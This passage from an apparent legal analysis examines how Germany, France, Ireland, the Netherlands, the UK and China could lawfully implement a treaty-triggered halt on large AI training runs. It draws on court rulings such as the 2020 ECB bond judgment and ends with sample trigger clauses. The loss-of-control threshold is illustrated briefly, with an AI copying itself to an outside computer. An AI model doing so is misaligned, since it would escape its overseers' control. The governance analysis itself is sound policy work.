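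Under Germany's Beef Labelling Act, breaking directly applicable European rules on beef labelling was punishable by up to a year in prison, but only where a ministry regulation had designated the breach as an offence. The Federal Constitutional Court declared these provisions void in *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016) because they violated Articles 80(1) and 103(2) of the Basic Law. Article 103(2) requires the law to define a crime before anyone commits it. According to the summary published with the decision, readers could not tell from the statute which breaches were criminal, because parliament had given the ministry blanket authority to choose them.

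The government argued that people in the meat trade knew which European regulation the statute meant, that the ministry's regulation referred to a fixed version of that European regulation, and that the penalty was low, but these arguments did not save the law. The government's bill to amend the statute and repeal the ministry's regulation came two years after the decision (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes und milchrechtlicher Bestimmungen*, 2018). A similar defect in the halt statute could leave Germany without a criminal penalty for a long time.

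Four years later the court upheld a similar clause with a heavier penalty of up to three years in prison. The managing director of a meat company faced charges over a pork product that contained cartilage from pigs' throats, which EU hygiene rules prohibit in meat products. Again the statute referred to European rules and left a ministry to designate the offences. But it covered only European rules whose content corresponded to rules the ministry could have made itself under powers defined in the same statute. According to the summary published with the Federal Constitutional Court's *Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer Strafnorm des Lebensmittel-, Bedarfsgegenstände- und Futtermittelgesetzbuchs* (2020), parliament had therefore decided what to punish and left the ministry only technical details. A reader had to follow several cross-references to find the offence, but the court expected industrial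 food producers to have the expertise to do so.

Courts could expect at least as much from companies that train the largest AI models, so technical language in the halt statute should not be a problem. The content of the offence matters more. Parliament could make it a crime to continue a training run above the compute limit more than 72 hours after the government publishes the panel's finding. A manager could read that provision years in advance and know what it prohibited. If parliament instead punished breaches of "any measure adopted by the panel", the clause would have the same defect as the beef law. Neither of the food cases involved an offence that a foreign vote activated, so some uncertainty would remain even with careful wording.

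### A vote modelled on troop deployments

German troops generally need the Bundestag's approval before they take part in armed operations abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnote to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) requires approval once there is a concrete expectation that soldiers will become involved in armed conflict. It also allows courts to fully review whether that point has been reached, so the government cannot avoid a vote by describing a mission as harmless.

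The Bundestag approves military deployments by resolution. This can be much faster than passing even a short statute, because it requires no bill, no Bundesrat vote and no signature from the federal president. A resolution can authorise the government to use soldiers already under its command, but imposing new duties or restrictions on a private company requires a statute.

A drafter could combine the two by writing the whole duty into the statute and providing that it takes effect when the Bundestag resolves that the panel's finding meets the statutory definition. If members might not be able to meet within 72 hours, the statute could let a minister order the halt immediately, with the order lapsing unless the Bundestag confirms it within, for example, two weeks. Members would then vote on an actual finding about specific models, which would answer much of the objection that parliament had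 consented too early.

The drawback is that the Bundestag could refuse. Developers elsewhere would already have stopped, and Germany would be in breach of the treaty unless the treaty allowed for national confirmation. The North Atlantic Treaty allows for this by having members carry out its terms "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". Other governments might accept similar wording in a halt treaty, but if many countries used it, nobody could be sure that a panel vote would lead to a halt.

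### If the EU joins the treaty

The EU already regulates AI, so it might join a halt treaty alongside its member states. Germany's representative in the Council would then also vote on whether the EU should sign. Opponents could ask the Federal Constitutional Court to stop that vote, as opponents did with CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada. The court's *Applications for a preliminary injunction in the “CETA” proceedings unsuccessful* (2016) reports that the judges refused to prevent the German representative from approving the agreement, five days before the Council expected to decide, but attached conditions. One was that, until the court ruled on the main case, the German government had to ensure that decisions by the joint committee set up under CETA had sufficient democratic legitimacy.

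An international trigger panel would raise the same concern more strongly. The EU and Canada are the only members of the CETA committee, and the EU must agree to its decisions. Under the model halt, other countries' institutes could outvote those of all the EU states combined.

The EU could also write the halt into a regulation, which would bind German companies directly. The Federal Constitutional Court would then be limited to ultra vires and identity review, where challengers are less likely to win than in an ordinary dispute over the precision of a German statute. The Bundestag would have less control than under a purely national arrangement, unless the treaty also covered matters the member states had kept for themselves. Germany would then have to ratify the treaty separately under Article 59(2).

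A company could also challenge the regulation under EU law by arguing that it gives an outside body too much discretion. The EU's Court of Justice would decide that question. A regulation that defined the threshold precisely and required the European Commission to issue the stop order would be easier to defend, because an EU institution would be legally responsible for the order.

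## Reviewing the expert body afterwards: the 2020 bond-purchase judgment

A body may exceed its power even if a parliament defined that power precisely and approved it in the proper form. The German court had reserved ultra vires review for such cases in its Lisbon judgment, and in May 2020 it used that review against two EU institutions. One was the European Central Bank (ECB), which runs monetary policy for the euro countries. Like the trigger panel, the ECB is made up of experts whose decisions affect people far outside their own field, and it takes no instructions from governments.

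### The purchases and the complaints

In early 2015 inflation in the euro area was far below the ECB's target of just under 2 percent. On 4 March the ECB launched the Public Sector Purchase Programme, and on 9 March it and the national central banks began buying government bonds. They bought the bonds from investors because the EU treaties forbid central banks to lend directly to governments. The purchases put money into the economy and lowered interest rates, which the ECB expected to encourage borrowing and spending and so raise prices.

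According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), the programme was the largest of four that together bought €60 billion of assets a month at first and €80 billion a month from April 2016. The central banks then reduced their purchases, and for most of 2019 they only replaced maturing bonds. They resumed net purchases in November 2019. By then they had bought about €2.09 trillion under this programme alone. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, was responsible for roughly a quarter of the national banks' share.

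The first complaints reached the German court in 2015 (Mayer 2020, *To Boldly Go Where No Court Has Gone Before*). One group of complainants had more than 1,700 members. A German constitutional complaint can only challenge German public authority, so the complainants could not sue the ECB. They argued that the federal government and the Bundestag had violated their right to vote by doing nothing while the ECB made economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to the member states. To decide whether the German institutions should have acted, the judges first had to decide whether the ECB had exceeded its powers.

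On 18 July 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court suspended the case and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the European Central Bank's bond purchases amounted to forbidden lending to governments, and whether a programme that had already reached €1.5 trillion still counted as monetary policy.

The EU court upheld the programme in *Weiss* on 11 December 2018. It classified the purchases as monetary policy because they aimed at stable prices and used a method the treaties allow. The purchases also affected banks and governments' borrowing costs, but this did not change the classification, even if the ECB had foreseen and accepted those effects, because every change in interest rates has similar ones. The court then found no manifest error in the ECB's judgment that the programme was suitable and necessary. In its view, on such complex questions the ECB only had to use its economic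 expertise and the technical means available to it.

The German judges held a two-day hearing in July 2019, at which they questioned economists and bankers. The ECB chose not to attend.

### Why the EU court's ruling did not bind

On 5 May 2020 the German judges ruled, by seven votes to one, largely for the complainants. They first had to explain why they could depart from the answer they had requested from the EU court. Normally they accept that court's reading of EU law even if they see weighty arguments against it. But its authority in Germany comes from the German statute approving the EU treaties. In the judges' view, parliament had authorised the EU court to interpret the treaties, with some room for error, but not to reach results that were incomprehensible and therefore arbitrary.

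The German court will call an EU act ultra vires only if the excess of power is manifest and shifts power from the member states to the EU in a structurally significant way. The shift is generally structurally significant if the EU would have needed a treaty amendment to do the same thing lawfully.

The judges found both conditions met, mainly because of how the EU court had applied proportionality, which requires that a measure suit its aim, go no further than necessary, and not cause harm out of proportion to its benefits. The EU court had distinguished only loosely between monetary and economic policy and relied on proportionality to keep the ECB within its powers. Yet when it compared harms and benefits, almost the only economic effect it considered was the risk that central banks would lose money. It had also accepted the ECB's stated aim without testing it.

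The judges thought that a body with wide discretion could gradually enlarge its own mandate if courts reviewed its decisions only for manifest error. They pointed out that in most other fields the EU court considers a measure's real effects, for example when an apparently neutral rule works against one group in practice, and they saw no reason to treat a central bank differently. They considered strict review more important because of the ECB's independence, which leaves voters little influence over central bankers. They said that independence protects the way the ECB uses its powers but does not let it decide how far those powers extend.

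### Why the ECB had exceeded its powers

The judges were no longer bound by the EU court's answer on this point, so they examined the ECB's decisions themselves. They accepted the aim of raising inflation and agreed that buying bonds could in principle serve it. But they found little more in the decisions than statements that inflation remained too low and that no milder means would work. They found no forecast of the economic side effects and no comparison of those effects with the expected benefit.

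The judges then described what the ECB should have considered. Governments could borrow more cheaply and so had less reason to reform their finances. Commercial banks could pass risky bonds to the central banks. Savers and private pension schemes faced losses, house prices were rising sharply in some cities, and cheap credit allowed failing companies to stay in business. The ECB might also become dependent on governments, because it could no longer end the programme without endangering the currency. These effects would grow with the programme's size and length, so the judges expected the ECB to give more thorough reasons the longer it continued.

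The judges held that they could not tell whether the harm outweighed the benefit, because the ECB had not shown how it had weighed the two. They also rejected the claim that the purchases were disguised loans to governments. They relied mainly on the rule that central banks could hold no more than 33 percent of a government's bond issue, and on the division of purchases according to each country's share in the ECB's capital.

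German authorities and courts may not help prepare or carry out an ultra vires act. The judges gave the Bundesbank a transition period of at most three months, after which it had to stop buying bonds under the programme and arrange to sell those it held, unless the ECB adopted a new decision showing that the programme was proportionate. The government and the Bundestag had to press the ECB to assess the programme's proportionality. The Federal Constitutional Court stated in its press summary, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), that the ruling did not concern measures against the coronavirus crisis.

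### How the dispute ended

The ECB's Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of its purchases on 3 and 4 June 2020, within a month of the judgment, and decided to continue them. It published an account of the discussion on 25 June. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) describes what followed. On 26 June the Bundesbank gave the finance ministry several ECB documents, some classified. On the same day, the ministry concluded that the documents met the court's demands. It forwarded them to the Bundestag, whose members could read them in its secret records office.

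On 2 July the Bundestag resolved by a broad majority that the ECB had made a sufficient assessment. The right-wing AfD voted against and the Left party abstained. Four members from parties that had proposed the resolution filed dissenting statements, complaining that the documents were in English, partly classified and inadequate. The vote came 58 days after the judgment, so the Bundesbank never had to withdraw.

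Some of the complainants asked the court on 5 August 2020 to order the government and the Bundestag to show them the documents. Another applied to have the Bundesbank stop its purchases. The court dismissed both applications on 29 April 2021 and published the decision on 18 May. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021), an enforcement order can only give effect to the original judgment, so the judges could not use one to review what institutions had done since. They added that the applications would have failed anyway, because the government and the Bundestag have wide discretion over how to remedy a violation and had clearly not been idle. The court did not decide whether the ECB's new reasons were adequate in every respect.

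The campaign group Bündnis Bürgerwille objected in *Alliance Citizens' Will regrets decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2021) that most of the documents were secret and that even the judges had not seen them. The objection has some force, because the court had demanded reasons that others could check and then left the checking to politicians who wanted Germany to stay in the programme.

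The European dispute lasted longer. European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records that the EU court responded on 8 May 2020 that it alone can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law. The European Commission opened infringement proceedings, its procedure against member states that breach EU law, on 9 June 2021. The Bundestag had accepted the ECB's reasons long before then, but the Commission called the judgment "a dangerous precedent" for courts in other countries, according to Brussels Report's *Primacy of EU law is being undermined* (2021).

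Germany replied to the Commission on 3 August, according to a published request for the Commission's files, *(Follow-up) Infringement action concerning German Constitutional Court's PSPP judgment*. Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB ‘quantitative easing’* reports that the Commission closed the case on 2 December 2021. The German government had formally recognised the primacy of EU law and the authority of the EU court. It had also promised to use the means at its disposal to avoid another such ruling, although a government cannot tell independent judges how to decide.

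### Criticism and defence

Critics mostly object to the way the German judges treated the EU court. A contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2021) argues that the judges undermined the EU court's position as the only judge of whether EU acts are valid, and with it the uniform application of EU law. Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well*, writes that they brushed aside a ruling they had themselves requested. They could have sent the case back with further questions but, as Rocha notes in a guide to the infringement case, did not.

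The judgment's use of proportionality is also legally problematic, and *Paradoxes of Ultra-Vires Review* (2020) counts it among the judgment's difficulties. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the principle of conferral governs the limits of the EU's powers, while proportionality governs their use. The German judges inferred from a failure of proportionality that the ECB had exceeded those limits, and so treated a gap in its reasons as a lack of power. They could reply that one bond purchase can serve both monetary and economic policy, so its effects are important evidence of which policy it belongs to. That is a fair point, but under this approach an expert body cannot be sure, when it acts, that it is within its powers.

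The requirement that an excess of power be "manifest" is also easier to meet than it sounds. The judges said that an excess can be manifest even if scholars disagree about it, and even if it only emerges from a careful and detailed analysis. An expert body could therefore follow respectable legal advice and still be found to have manifestly exceeded its powers.

The court argued that if national courts gave up ultra vires review completely, EU institutions alone would decide how far their powers reach, and could in effect amend the treaties. The judges admitted that EU law would fall apart if every country readily used such review, and they expected it to be rare. They had consulted the EU court before ruling and allowed time for a correction, and they asked only for an explanation, which the ECB's council produced within a month. This defence is weaker for the ECB, which already answers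 to a court, than it would be for a body that answers to none, and the model halt names no tribunal to review the panel.

### The reasons a panel would have to give

If German judges applied the same standard to a trigger vote, the panel would have to identify the evidence that AI had crossed the threshold and show how that evidence met each part of the definition. It is harder to say whether the panel should also weigh side effects, such as the cost to companies and the loss of useful research.

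The ECB had to weigh side effects because it chose how much to buy and for how long. A panel that only decides whether a model has copied itself to an outside computer makes no comparable choice. Requiring it to consider lost revenue would bring back the policy judgment that American courts distrust. A drafter can avoid this conflict by dividing the work between the panel and the legislature.

| Reasons the judges expected from the ECB | Counterpart in the model halt | Who should supply them |
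|---|---|---|
| Why the measure serves its aim | Evidence that AI has met the written definition | The panel, when it votes |
| Why milder means would not work | Why stopping only some developers or some training runs would not be enough | The legislature, when it passes the statute |
| A forecast of side effects | Expected losses to companies, research and customers | The legislature, with later updates from the national agency |
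| A comparison of benefit and harm | Why preventing loss of control justifies those losses | The legislature |
| Fuller reasons as time passes | Why the halt is still needed | The panel on the facts, the legislature on the costs |

The German court might not accept that the legislature had settled the balance in advance if the halt turned out to be much longer or more damaging than its members had expected. This is why the last row matters most. A statute that requires the legislature to review the costs at fixed intervals would be safer than one that relies on a single forecast made years before the vote.

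Secrecy would also make review harder, because a full account of the panel's tests could teach others how to build a dangerous model. The ECB had a similar problem with the waiting period between a government issuing a bond and the central banks first buying it. It kept the length secret so that investors could not exploit it, and the EU court required no more detail than "in days rather than weeks". The German judges agreed that the ECB could withhold the figure beforehand, but saw no good reason to withhold it afterwards, when a court would need it to check whether the banks had followed the rule. By analogy, the panel could keep dangerous technical details from the public, but it should have to give a court the evidence behind its vote.

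The timing problem is easier to solve. The panel could publish a short statement with its vote to start the 72 hours, and a full explanation some weeks later.

### Whether the review reaches a body outside the EU

The 2020 test covers "institutions, bodies, offices and agencies" of the EU. Like the Lisbon rules, it is based on Article 23 of the Basic Law, so its wording does not cover a panel created by a separate treaty.

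The test rests on a broader principle that public power exercised in Germany must be traceable to the voters. An international body loses that connection when it goes beyond what parliament approved. The judges again cited the Eurocontrol decision, as well as the 2001 NATO judgment, so they did not treat the limits on transferred power as specific to the EU. A German court would therefore probably be willing to ask whether the panel had stayed within its treaty.

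It is less certain how serious an error the German court would require. The judges set a high bar for EU acts partly because the EU treaties assign their own interpretation to the EU court. The panel could not expect the same restraint without a tribunal of its own. A tribunal set up by the treaty might earn some deference, but the 2020 judgment shows that such deference has limits.

A developer might not need ultra vires review. It could ask an administrative court to cancel the stop order because the panel's finding did not fit the statutory definition. If the statute made the finding conclusive, the developer could rely on Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which guarantees access to a court to challenge acts of public authority. The judges cited that article in 2020 when they refused to treat the ECB's statement of its aims as sufficient.

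If a German court found that the panel had exceeded its powers, the enforcing agency could no longer take part in the halt. German companies could resume training while their competitors elsewhere remained under the treaty duty. A halt would be harder to sustain after losing a participant than the bond purchases, which other central banks could have continued without the Bundesbank, though at a smaller scale.

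### Five years under challenge

The bond programme had run for more than five years when the German court ruled against it. The EU court took almost 17 months to answer the German court's questions, and the German court then took as long again to rule. The German court had refused several requests for interim orders, so the purchases continued throughout. Between May 2017 and November 2019, the total grew by about €550 billion.

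Delay of this kind favours whoever has already acted, which was the ECB in the bond case and would be the panel once a halt had begun. Unless a court suspended the stop order in the meantime, a developer that obeyed it could win its case years later, after its staff and investors had left.

Renewing the halt regularly would help to keep it proportionate but could make this worse. In 2021 the judges declined to examine the ECB's new reasons in proceedings to enforce the 2020 judgment, so anyone who wanted to challenge those reasons had to bring a new case. A panel that issued a new finding every three months could similarly replace each finding before the courts had ruled on it. The German implementing statute should therefore let a company that has challenged one finding extend the same lawsuit to each renewal.

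## Advance consent in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and China

France's Constitutional Council ruled on the Lisbon Treaty eighteen months before the German court did. It required France to amend its constitution, whereas the German court asked only for new statutes.

Several European states and China would matter to a halt treaty. Britain and France have leading AI developers, Ireland has many of Europe's data centres, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

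### France

Under Article 54 of the French constitution, the president, the prime minister, the head of either house of parliament or sixty members of either house can ask the Constitutional Council to examine a treaty before ratification. If the Council finds that a clause conflicts with the constitution, France must amend the constitution before it can ratify the treaty. The president referred the Lisbon Treaty to the Council on the day governments signed it, and the Council ruled a week later.

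Under the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2007-560 DC du 20 décembre 2007* (2007), France must amend its constitution before ratifying a treaty that contradicts it, threatens constitutional rights or undermines the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty. The Conseil treated counter-terrorism, border control and judicial cooperation as inherent in that sovereignty. Moving from unanimity to majority voting in such fields required an amendment because France would lose its power to block a decision.

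The Council applied the same rule to bridging clauses, even though governments could use them only by unanimous agreement. It did so because the later change would not require ratification, so nobody could bring it before the Council. The Council accepted another clause that let governments revise EU policies, because that clause referred to each state's constitutional rules, which in France meant a new statute.

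The French Parliament amended the constitution on 4 February 2008, 46 days after the ruling. The amendment added Article 88-7, which lets the two houses jointly oppose some later changes to EU voting rules (République française, 2008).

In 2017 members of the National Assembly referred CETA, the EU-Canada trade agreement, to the Conseil constitutionnel, partly because decisions of CETA's joint committee bind the parties. In *Decision no. 2017-749 DC of 31 July 2017* (2017), the Conseil accepted the committee because it can act only by mutual consent of the EU and Canada. The EU's position on matters that belong to the member states also needs their common agreement. The Conseil added that France may not bind itself irrevocably in a field inherent in national sovereignty, but found that CETA lay outside such fields and that the agreement allowed withdrawal on 180 days' notice.

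The model halt has no such safeguard, since the panel could outvote the French institute. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the power to stop private AI training is inherent in national sovereignty. A government could call the halt industrial regulation, much like the trade rules in CETA. That description would be harder to defend if the halt covered military models or carried prison sentences.

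The government could also rely on the preamble to the 1946 constitution, in which France accepts limits on its sovereignty that are needed to defend peace, provided other states do the same. But presenting the halt as a matter of peace and security brings it closer to the core of sovereignty. The Council cited the same passage when it reviewed the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1999, and still required an amendment. France would do best to refer a halt treaty to the Council before ratification and allow several months for a possible amendment.

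### Ireland

Ireland's Supreme Court considered CETA five years after the French decision and reached the opposite result. CETA would let Canadian investors claim damages from Ireland before special tribunals. The government planned to ratify it after a resolution of the Dáil, the lower house, without passing a statute. Patrick Costello, a Green member of the Dáil, sued to prevent this. He could sue without showing that CETA would harm him personally, because any Irish citizen acting in good faith can challenge a treaty before ratification.

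According to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*, the High Court dismissed the case because the tribunals operated only in international law. The Supreme Court disagreed, four to three, in November 2022. Existing arbitration law would have obliged the High Court to enforce the tribunals' awards almost automatically, and the majority thought this took power from the Irish courts.

In the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Costello v The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General* (2022), Justice Gerard Hogan also objected to the joint committee, which could issue interpretations of CETA that bound the tribunals. He thought that many of these would really be amendments, made without a vote in the Dáil, any limit in the text or supervision by a court. He concluded that this breached Article 5 of the constitution, which declares Ireland a sovereign and democratic state. Justice Elizabeth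 Dunne gave the lead judgment, so Hogan's reasoning may not bind later courts.

Hogan and the French Council assessed the same committee. The Council relied on the mutual consent that the committee's decisions required, while Hogan saw no guarantee that Ireland could control those decisions. A trigger panel that decides by majority would fail Hogan's test and would lack the mutual consent requirement that satisfied the Council.

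*Costello v The Government of Ireland* (Transnational Dispute Management, 2022) records that six of the seven Irish judges agreed that, as a remedy, Parliament could amend the arbitration law to let the High Court refuse to enforce an award that seriously compromised Ireland's constitutional identity, its fundamental principles or its duties under EU law. Hogan stressed that this needed a statute passed by both houses, and that a Dáil resolution would not be enough.

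The model halt already includes a statute. An Irish drafter should add a similar power for the High Court to refuse a stop order. Some risk would remain. Hogan also wrote that the constitution allows only one legislature and that Ireland had amended it to accept outside bodies such as the International Criminal Court. If a later court treated the panel as a second legislature, Ireland would need a referendum. The government's best reply would again be that the panel only finds a fact.

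### The Netherlands

The Dutch constitution is the most permissive of the five. Article 92 of the Dutch government's *The Constitution of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2008* (2008) allows a treaty to confer "legislative, executive and judicial powers" on international institutions. Under Article 91, parliament must approve the treaty first, although a statute may allow tacit approval. If the treaty conflicts with the constitution, parliament can still approve it by two thirds of the votes cast in each house.

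Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, a decision of an international institution binds everyone once the government has published it, provided its content can bind individuals directly. It then overrides any conflicting statute. The panel's vote could therefore stop a Dutch developer even without an implementing statute.

Much would depend on the wording, as it does in the United States when courts decide whether a treaty is self-executing. A clause that only required states to make their developers stop would probably not bind companies directly. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court found a rule in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty precise enough to apply directly, and it set aside an exemption that let small cafés permit smoking.

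Parliament should still pass a statute, because a company's duty to stop means little without a penalty, and a criminal penalty must be based on an act of parliament. The government would also have to publish the panel's decision quickly enough to leave developers their 72 hours.

Dutch courts could not strike down the arrangement as unconstitutional, because Article 120 bars them from reviewing whether statutes and treaties comply with the constitution. The article remains in UN Women's copy of the *Constitution of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 1815, as amended to 2023*. A developer could instead rely on another treaty, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. Judges would then have to reconcile two international obligations.

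### The United Kingdom

Britain has no single written constitution that limits what Parliament may enact. Parliament can give a minister or an international body as much power as it likes, and judges cannot strike down the statute. But a treaty creates no duties for companies under British law until Parliament legislates, and judges read the legislation closely.

The United Kingdom's United Nations Act 1946 lets the government make whatever orders are "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain decisions of the UN Security Council. Parliament thus consented in 1946 to the enforcement of decisions that the Council might take decades later.

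The Treasury used this power in 2006 for two orders that froze the assets of terrorism suspects indefinitely. One order covered people on a UN committee's list. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the UN did not tell these people why they were listed and gave them no independent judge to appeal to. In January 2010 the court unanimously quashed the other order and, by six votes to one, the part of the UN-list order that automatically froze the assets of everyone listed. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010) reports that Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, relied on the history of the 1946 act to decide what Parliament had intended. As York University's *HMT v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed (UKSC)* (2010) explains, the judges thought that only Parliament could justify such serious interference with people's rights.

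The Treasury asked the UK Supreme Court to suspend its ruling for some weeks while the government prepared new legislation. The judges refused on 4 February, saying in *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* that the court should not help to "obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Parliament passed a temporary act that became law on 10 February.

A British halt statute should therefore state the duty in full. If it only let a minister make "necessary or expedient" orders after the vote, a developer could argue that Parliament had never clearly agreed to close down its work. That argument might fail, because a company's right to run a business is weaker than a person's need for money to live on, but a drafter loses nothing by avoiding it. If the statute imposed the halt directly and let developers appeal to a judge, they would have little left to challenge. Under the Human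 Rights Act 1998, a court could declare the statute incompatible with human rights, but the statute would stay in force.

The UK Parliament's freedom also makes its promise less secure, because no Parliament can bind the next. A later majority could repeal the halt, even while it is in force, ending developers' domestic duty to stop.

### China

Under China's constitution, the State Council, which is the central government, negotiates and concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a smaller body that acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify the most important ones. The statute on treaty-making, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Procedure* (1990), repeats this division. The State Council issued more detailed rules for its own part in 2022, according to China Justice Observer's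 *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022).

A halt treaty would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee. Under Article 19 of the 1990 law, in the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, changing or leaving a treaty follows the same procedure as concluding it. On paper, a new compute limit written into the treaty would therefore go back to the body that approved the original, much as the German court would require.

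China's constitution does not specify what force treaties have in domestic law. Some statutes have required courts to apply a treaty where it differs from Chinese law, mostly in commercial disputes with foreigners. On other subjects, the government usually carries out treaties through Chinese laws and regulations. The Standing Committee could impose the halt on developers by statute, or the State Council could do so by regulation.

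No court could then hold that they had consented too vaguely. China has no constitutional court, and its ordinary courts cannot strike down laws. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress interprets the constitution and supervises its enforcement. The Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) has a chapter on recording and reviewing legislation. A company may suggest that a regulation conflicts with the constitution, but the Standing Committee's staff decide whether to take the suggestion further. They are unlikely to do so against a treaty the Standing Committee has just approved.

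The main limit in China is political, because the Communist Party leads both bodies and its leaders would decide whether China joined the treaty and obeyed a vote. They could stop a training run within hours without a statute. They could also ignore the vote, and no Chinese developer, citizen or judge could make the state comply. Other governments would have to rely on inspections and on China's interest in preserving the treaty.

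### Binding everyone on the same day

Differences between these constitutions would first affect when a halt treaty takes effect. The Lisbon Treaty was due to enter into force on 1 January 2009 if every member state had ratified it by then, and otherwise on the first day of the month after the last one did. Irish voters rejected it in June 2008 and the German court held up ratification a year later, so it took effect only on 1 December 2009. A halt treaty with the same rule would take effect only after the last essential country had ratified it. If it took effect earlier, companies in the countries that had ratified would have a duty that their competitors elsewhere did not.

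Governments sometimes avoid this delay by applying a treaty provisionally. Most of CETA has applied since September 2017, although some national parliaments had still not approved it years later. But the governments left out the investor tribunals, which Ireland's court later found unacceptable. Governments could similarly start reporting and inspections under a halt treaty early, but the trigger would probably have to wait for full ratification.

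Once the treaty was in force, the panel's vote would bind every state at once, but companies' duties might begin at different times. Any country that needed a further legal step after the vote would probably miss the deadline, judging by how long such steps have taken.

| Country | Step | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Emergency act after the Supreme Court refused to suspend its asset-freezing ruling | 6 days |
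| France | Constitutional amendment after the 2007 ruling | 46 days |
| Germany | New statute in force after the Lisbon judgment | 87 days |
| Ireland | Second referendum after voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty | 477 days |

Even the British act, which Parliament rushed through to keep suspects' assets frozen, took twice as long as the model halt allows. The constitutional work therefore has to be done before the treaty enters into force. The treaty could require each government to show the others its implementing statute and, where its constitution allows, a court ruling that the treaty is valid. France can obtain such a ruling within weeks. China has no court that could give one, and Dutch courts are barred from ruling on the question, so a treaty that required a ruling from every party could never enter into force.

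## Choosing a design for the trigger

A treaty can require every country to stop its developers by the same hour and still let each country choose how to impose that duty in its own law. The five main designs differ in who turns the panel's finding into a legal duty. The sample clauses below apply each design to the model halt. In each clause, "the threshold" means the statute's definition of loss of control, and "the compute limit" means a number set in the statute.

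This comparison of speed assumes that the panel notifies every government as soon as it votes, that the national agency already knows who is training above the limit and has a standard order ready, and that no court suspends the halt. The delay is the time between the vote and the start of the developers' 72 hours. The estimated delays would be much longer if the agency first had to find the developers.

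### A: the panel orders companies directly

> When the Panel orders a developer to halt a training run, the developer shall stop that run within 72 hours. The Panel's order has the force of law.

This design adds no delay, but it is the hardest to defend in American courts. The panel would choose the companies and issue the command, so nobody could describe its work as fact-finding.

Recent litigation about horse racing shows how judges might react. In 2020 Congress let a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by a government agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the corporation's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The corporation could issue subpoenas,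 conduct searches, levy fines and go to court without the FTC's approval. The FTC could review the fines afterwards, but the judges did not think this was enough.

The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has upheld the same powers, and *Off to the Races* (2026), a note by the law firm FBT Gibbons, predicts that the dispute will return to the Supreme Court. The racing corporation is also a private body, whereas the panel's members would work for governments. But the ruling creates a difficulty for the panel's defenders. The judges held that the corporation's directors did not need to be appointed as federal officers, because the corporation was not part of the government. If the government made the same argument about the panel, a developer would reply that the stricter rule on power held outside the government must apply.

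German law is more permissive, because parliament could transfer this power to the panel under Article 24(1) of the Basic Law. The statute making the transfer would have to define what the panel may order. The treaty would also need a tribunal to review the panel's orders, because German administrative courts can cancel acts of German authorities but not orders from an international panel.

The most likely failure is that a developer ignores the order and national officials find they have no valid law to enforce it. An order sent to the wrong company would also be hard to correct, because no domestic official could withdraw it.

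### B: the statute makes the finding binding

> No person may continue a training run above the compute limit more than 72 hours after the Panel publishes a finding that an AI system has met the threshold. The Agency shall enforce this section.

This design puts the model halt in a domestic statute. Congress writes the whole duty and the panel supplies only the date, so the old cases on contingent legislation support it. No court has decided whether the finder may be foreign, and developers' best argument on that question draws on the D.C. Circuit's warning in *NRDC v. EPA*. The current test for delegation, the intelligible principle test, survived a recent challenge when the Supreme Court refused to hear the refrigerant company's case. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports that the justices rejected a chance to modify or replace the test, though refusing to hear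 a case does not endorse the ruling below.

This is probably the best automatic design for Germany, because the statute itself sets out the offence and the penalty. The main legal risk is a vague threshold.

The design adds no delay if the 72 hours run from the panel's own publication. Starting them from a notice in the national gazette is fairer to people who could face prison, but would add a delay of up to a day.

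The speed also means that a false alarm takes effect at once, because no national official can stop it. Conversely, the panel could fail to activate the duty because it deadlocks or never votes. And if a court struck out only the reference to the panel, the duty would remain in the statute but nothing could activate it.

### C: an official must confirm the finding

> Within 24 hours of receiving a finding by the Panel, the Secretary of Commerce shall order every developer above the compute limit to stop training within 72 hours. The Secretary may refuse only if the notice is not genuine or the vote fell short of the majority the treaty requires.

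Confirmation adds one day. A government could recover it by giving developers 48 hours instead of 72, so that training would still stop on the third day.

The design is meant to ensure that an international body's vote binds an American company only after an American official signs off. Section 811(d)(1) of the Controlled Substances Act works in a similar way and has survived for decades. But judges may question the value of the official's signature when the official cannot refuse to sign.

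In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a procedure in a deficit-reduction law that required the president to order whatever spending cuts the comptroller general, the head of Congress's audit office, specified. The Court treated the comptroller general as the person who decided, although the president signed the order. It objected that Congress could remove the comptroller general, and so kept control over someone who was executing the law. That reason does not apply to a foreign panel, but the Court's willingness to look past the signature to the person who made the decision does.

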